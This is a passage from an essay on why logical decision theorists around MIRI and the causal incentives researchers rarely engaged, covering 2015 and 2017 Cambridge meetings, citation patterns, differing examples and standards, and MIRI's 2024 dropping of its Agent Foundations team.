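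Ilya Shpitser, a causal inference expert by profession, posted on the same forum. The HAART example was a criticism of EDT, and Shpitser was less critical of logical decision theory. Shpitser wrote that CDT fails on Newcomb's problem because its language can't express linked decisions, and that the right answer is to extend that language, which is essentially what TDT does. In another LessWrong discussion, a defender of logical decision theory took a position close to Shpitser's on the formal question, agreeing that do(·) gives the right answer once the graph is correct, but said that the hard part is knowing which graph to draw.

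Shpitser once gave a talk at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford on solving Newcomb-type problems with causal graphs. In a comment collected in *All of IlyaShpitser's Comments + Replies*, he said the idea wasn't original, since Spohn had published something similar in 2012. (Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a 2012 article by Spohn.) He added that none of this was interesting or relevant for AI safety, and pointed to the large literature that uses causal ideas to study robustness and fairness. Another user, Chris Leong, asked why he had given the talk if he thought so.

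Shpitser's exchange with Tom Everitt, in the same collection, was friendlier. Shpitser recommended two papers on policies that operate only along some causal paths. Everitt replied that one looked quite relevant to something the working group was doing in a rather different context, adding, "that's the benefit of speaking the same language!" Everitt and colleagues also cite two papers on fairness that Shpitser co-wrote. So a statistician and a safety researcher could easily trade references on path-specific effects. Shpitser knew the decision theory just as well, but didn't see the point of it.

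### Two meetings in Cambridge

In May 2015 Cambridge's philosophy faculty hosted a week-long conference, organised with MIRI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's announcement, *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)*, describes the subject as agents whose confidence about what they will decide affects their deliberation. MIRI and two philosophical charities helped fund the conference.

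MIRI's *Self-Prediction in Decision Theory and AI* (2015) lists 20 speakers. They included Soares, Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire from MIRI, along with Hájek, Price and Joyce. Reuben Stern, who was working on a decision theory based on causal graphs, also spoke, as did Joseph Halpern, a Cornell computer scientist who has written extensively on structural causal models. In principle, this is the mix of people that a joint research programme would need.

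Afterwards MIRI counted at least six talks on issues from its technical agenda. Soares's talk, "What is a what if?", was about theories of counterfactuals for AI, and Vladimir Slepnev of Google spoke on decision-making with logical counterfactuals. But five of the six speakers already had a tie to MIRI, as staff, as a research associate or as a past workshop attendee, and the sixth talk was a public lecture by Stuart Russell that coincided with the conference. The list is good evidence that MIRI presented its ideas to philosophers and computer scientists, but no evidence that any of them adopted those ideas.

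The second meeting, DECISION-AI's *Decision Theory & the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, took place at Trinity College in July 2017. Research centres in Cambridge and Munich organised it and meant it to be the first of a regular series. None of its ten speakers listed MIRI as an affiliation. Halpern and Stern spoke again, and Pedro Ortega of DeepMind, later a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, gave a talk on bounded rationality.

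Several of the abstracts resemble early versions of disputes in this field. Frederick Eberhardt warned that variables that are functions of one another create no formal problem in a purely probabilistic model, but that causal models further restrict which variables one may use. Halpern described agents that choose between Turing machines and lose utility the longer the machine runs, which is closer to choosing a rule R than to choosing an act D. R.A. Briggs argued that real cases in which causal and evidential rules disagree are rare, and that one can often handle them by changing another part of the problem description.

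Ramana Kumar, presenting joint work with Daniel Kokotajlo, distinguished the question of what the norms of instrumental reasoning are from the question of which decision procedures to install in AI systems, institutions and, if possible, ourselves. Kumar held that CDT and EDT, the most popular answers to the first question, "are clearly not good answers" to the second. Kumar later joined DeepMind and co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, so at least one contributor to the causal work had already argued publicly that designers should look beyond CDT.

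Neither meeting brought today's two groups together, because the working group didn't exist until 2019. In 2015, logical decision theorists met academic philosophers. The 2017 meeting was between academic philosophers and two people who later wrote about causal incentives. Only Halpern and Stern spoke at both meetings, and they belong to neither group.

### Who cites whom

Reference lists are another measure of contact between the two groups, though a crude one. The table covers four works chosen because they are central to the subject, so they are not a random sample.

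| Work | What it takes from the other tradition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues, *Agent Incentives* (2021) | a paper on reward learning co-written by Stuart Armstrong, who spoke in 2015 as a MIRI research associate | FDT, UDT, TDT and Newcomb's problem |
| Kenton and colleagues, *Discovering Agents* (2022) | a post by Garrabrant on time and agency, and a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI risk | FDT, UDT and TDT |
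| Yudkowsky and Soares, *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) | two works by Pearl | influence diagrams |
| *Operationalizing FDT* (2026) | the do-operator | everything the working group has published |

Logical decision theorists borrow freely from Pearl's tools. Levinstein and Soares, for example, define CDT with the do-operator in *The Journal of Philosophy*. The two causal papers draw on ideas about agency and risk from MIRI's circle, but don't use its decision theory.

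Kenton and colleagues draw on Garrabrant, who describes agents as ways for the future to influence the past through the agent's model of the future. They write that their own definition closely matches this description. In their example, a mouse moves before it finds the cheese, but an arrow runs backward from the mechanism that places the cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

The missing citations are harder to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares could not have cited a group that formed two years later. FDT had little bearing on *Agent Incentives*, because nobody predicts or copies the agents in its examples. *Operationalizing FDT* is the clearest case of overlooked related work. It is about how to define an intervention in a logical-causal graph, and it appeared three years after MacDermott and colleagues wrote FDT down in almost the same notation. But it is one forum post, and forum posts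 seldom survey the literature.

Four works are too few to establish how often either group cites the other, and these four make the groups look more separate than they are. MacDermott and colleagues discuss Yudkowsky and Soares in detail and cite the exchange between MIRI and Open Philanthropy. Including their work would make the causal side look much better informed.

### Different questions, different examples

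The two groups probably rarely meet partly because causal researchers want to predict what a trained system will do, while logical decision theorists want to know what an agent should do. But Yudkowsky and Soares also write with designers in mind. They point out that computer programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict, and conclude that AI systems will frequently face Newcomb-like dilemmas with one another. They add that programmers who act on predictions about their own system are likely to put it in such a dilemma.

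Objections to this use of decision theory tend to come from academic philosophers. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that a decision theory is about which decisions are wise, not how to program an AI. A reply on LessWrong called this an attempt to win by definition. In Kumar's division of labour, logical decision theorists and the working group are both doing the second project, while the critic is defending the first. So a difference in questions explains the distance between MIRI and philosophy departments better than it explains the distance between MIRI and the working group.

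The difference in examples explains more of why the two groups rarely meet. The working group developed its methods on recommenders and grade predictors, and Everitt and colleagues list later applications to value learning, reward tampering and whether a system lets people interrupt it. In standard versions of these problems, nothing depends on a prediction of the agent's algorithm, so CDT and FDT recommend the same actions. A researcher could work on them for years without needing to know about FDT.

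This also fits the exceptions. MacDermott and colleagues turned to FDT because people can copy AI systems and inspect their code. Kenton and colleagues came close to it with a game in which an agent gains through its decision rule rather than its act. In each case, the causal researchers took up the issue when they could not avoid it in their own models.

If Briggs is right that Newcomb-like cases are rare in real life, the separation has done little harm. That claim was easier to defend in 2017 than it is now, when many AI agents run on the same few models.

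### Venues and reputations

Shpitser argues that academics ignore work of this kind because intellectuals compete for attention, much as "content creators" do, and win it partly through clarity and rigour. Nobody, in Shpitser's view, has time for "half-baked ramblings on a blog or forum somewhere". This is one academic's opinion, but it describes a real difficulty. A researcher who wants to learn about updatelessness has to piece it together from posts and comment threads, some more than 15 years old, in which the writers change their minds as they go.

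MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is an example of engagement across that barrier. Carl Shulman had suggested it as a quick way to understand the disagreement between academic decision theorists and "some folks in the rationality community". MacAskill apologised that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper and had few references, and warned readers not to expect replies in the comments. It still became one of the best-known criticisms of FDT. Posting on a forum made the critique easy to publish but gave people little reason to continue the discussion.

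Still, where the groups publish can't be the main obstacle between them. The working group explains its papers on the forum that logical decision theorists use, and Kenton and colleagues cite four posts from that forum. In the other direction, *Cheating Death in Damascus* appeared in a leading philosophy journal, but its theory did not become popular with philosophers.

Writers disagree about how unpopular functional decision theory (FDT) is among philosophers. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* jokes that it has at most one academic adherent. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, whose writer identifies as an adherent and claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist, proposes a version of FDT with firmer definitions. The LessWrong reply says that the most accomplished philosophers now do some of their work in industry, including at AI companies,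 and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT. None of these writers provides a survey, and popularity with philosophers is at best an indirect reason for a computer scientist to read or skip a theory.

The term "decision-theoretic" probably adds to the confusion. Shpitser (2022), in a comment on the statistician Philip Dawid's *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, describes Dawid's approach as using graphs, interventions and decision nodes but avoiding any mention of counterfactuals. A statistician who hears of a "decision-theoretic" approach to causality may therefore expect one without counterfactuals, whereas logical decision theory is largely a dispute about which counterfactuals to use. The causal incentives papers credit Dawid with an early form of their models, yet they use those models to calculate nested counterfactuals.

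### What counts as a finished result

The deepest disagreement is probably over what a theory must supply before anyone can use it. Kenton and colleagues give modellers some rules for choosing variables. It should be fully clear how to measure and intervene on each variable, since otherwise its causal relations are ill-defined. Variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. Kenton and colleagues take this second rule from a 2010 paper by Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock.

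The logical-causal graph of the twin prisoner's dilemma breaks both rules. Nobody knows how to intervene on F, the output of the algorithm, without changing which algorithm it is. F = cooperate also rules out D = defect, because the act D is whatever the algorithm returns. Someone who follows these rules would say that the graph isn't a causal model at all, rather than that it is an inaccurate one.

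The second rule is not absolute. Halpern and Hitchcock also co-wrote a 2023 paper on causal models with constraints, which deliberately allows variables that restrict one another. A logical decision theorist could fairly say that causal modelers are starting to address a problem that FDT has faced from the beginning. The first rule is the more serious obstacle, because a constraint between the twins' acts still needs a source.

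Logical decision theorists are willing to start from a theory's verdicts and define its terms later. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full specification of FDT needs an account of logical counterfactuals and a notion of similarity between algorithms, but they leave both to future work because FDT's advice in the cases they discuss is clear without them. This is a reasonable way to argue with philosophers, who often test a theory by its verdicts on examples. It is much less useful to an engineer, who needs to know whether two particular systems are similar enough.

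Yet the two groups agree that FDT lacks a method for learning logical dependence from observation and experiment, like the one Pearl found for causal dependence. Whether someone can find one is the first open question listed at the end of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, and MacDermott and colleagues call the same gap FDT's epistemic problem. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as a reason to do more research on FDT, while MacDermott and colleagues treat it as a reason to try updateless EDT.

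Some philosophers doubt that causal models suit decision theory at all. Schwarz became "even more reserved" about using them there because of the spurious correlations in Stern's intervention-based theory. A logical decision theorist who sought help from causal modelling would thus find sceptics among philosophers as well as statisticians.

### Stated reasons and guesses

Researchers have publicly given only a few of these reasons as their own. Shpitser's dismissal is explicit, but Shpitser doesn't belong to the working group or speak for it. MacDermott and colleagues, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, pass over FDT for the practical reasons already described, not for lack of interest.

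The rest is inferred from what people wrote and where they published it. Professional incentives may matter, since a theorem about recommender systems is easier to publish at a machine-learning conference than a new account of impossible suppositions. But researchers could just as easily have left out a citation because they didn't know the work, lacked space or sensibly judged it irrelevant.

Bad timing is an underrated reason the two groups have rarely met. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI dates its focus on Agent Foundations, the programme that included its decision theory, from 2013. Between 2017 and 2020 it worked mainly on new, engineering-heavy projects. The working group began in 2019, so when causal researchers started to publish on incentives, MIRI, the organisation most likely to take an interest, had only a team still working on Agent Foundations.

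### After MIRI's change of course

MIRI gave up that team in 2024, when it made policy and communications its top priority. According to its newsletter, senior leaders considered changing the team's focus, or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided that parting ways made the most sense. MIRI praised the team's work and linked the change to the prospects of significant results in the time available. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) says that MIRI had eliminated the team and that Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month.

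In the discussion of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a staff member wrote that the leadership as a whole didn't have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep supporting it, though the writer still thought its existence was good on balance. This was a judgement about how a small organisation should use what MIRI saw as the last years before very capable AI. It doesn't imply that the leadership had come to think logical counterfactuals were a mistake.

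Supporters set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, to apply for grants on behalf of several former members. It received relatively little money, and people kept applying individually. Some commenters saw an advantage in the split, because funders who dislike MIRI's politics might fund the research. Others worried that the field no longer had an institutional home. A member of MIRI's communications team later said that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

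The causal researchers have had steadier employers, among them Google DeepMind and several universities. In January 2026 the Causal Incentives Working Group's *Papers* page still described the group as researchers who use causal models to understand agent incentives. The page is weak evidence that the group is still active, but members were also publishing on world models and goal-directedness in 2025.

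Logical decision theory continues in 2026 mostly through individuals. Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* thanks Soares for discussions "long ago". *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* jokes that a single well-written blog post was enough to make the subject fashionable again. The theory has readers and critics, but its authors no longer have an organisation like the MIRI of 2015, which could help pay for a week in Cambridge with Halpern. Anyone who wanted to hold such a meeting again, this time with the working group invited, would need another sponsor.
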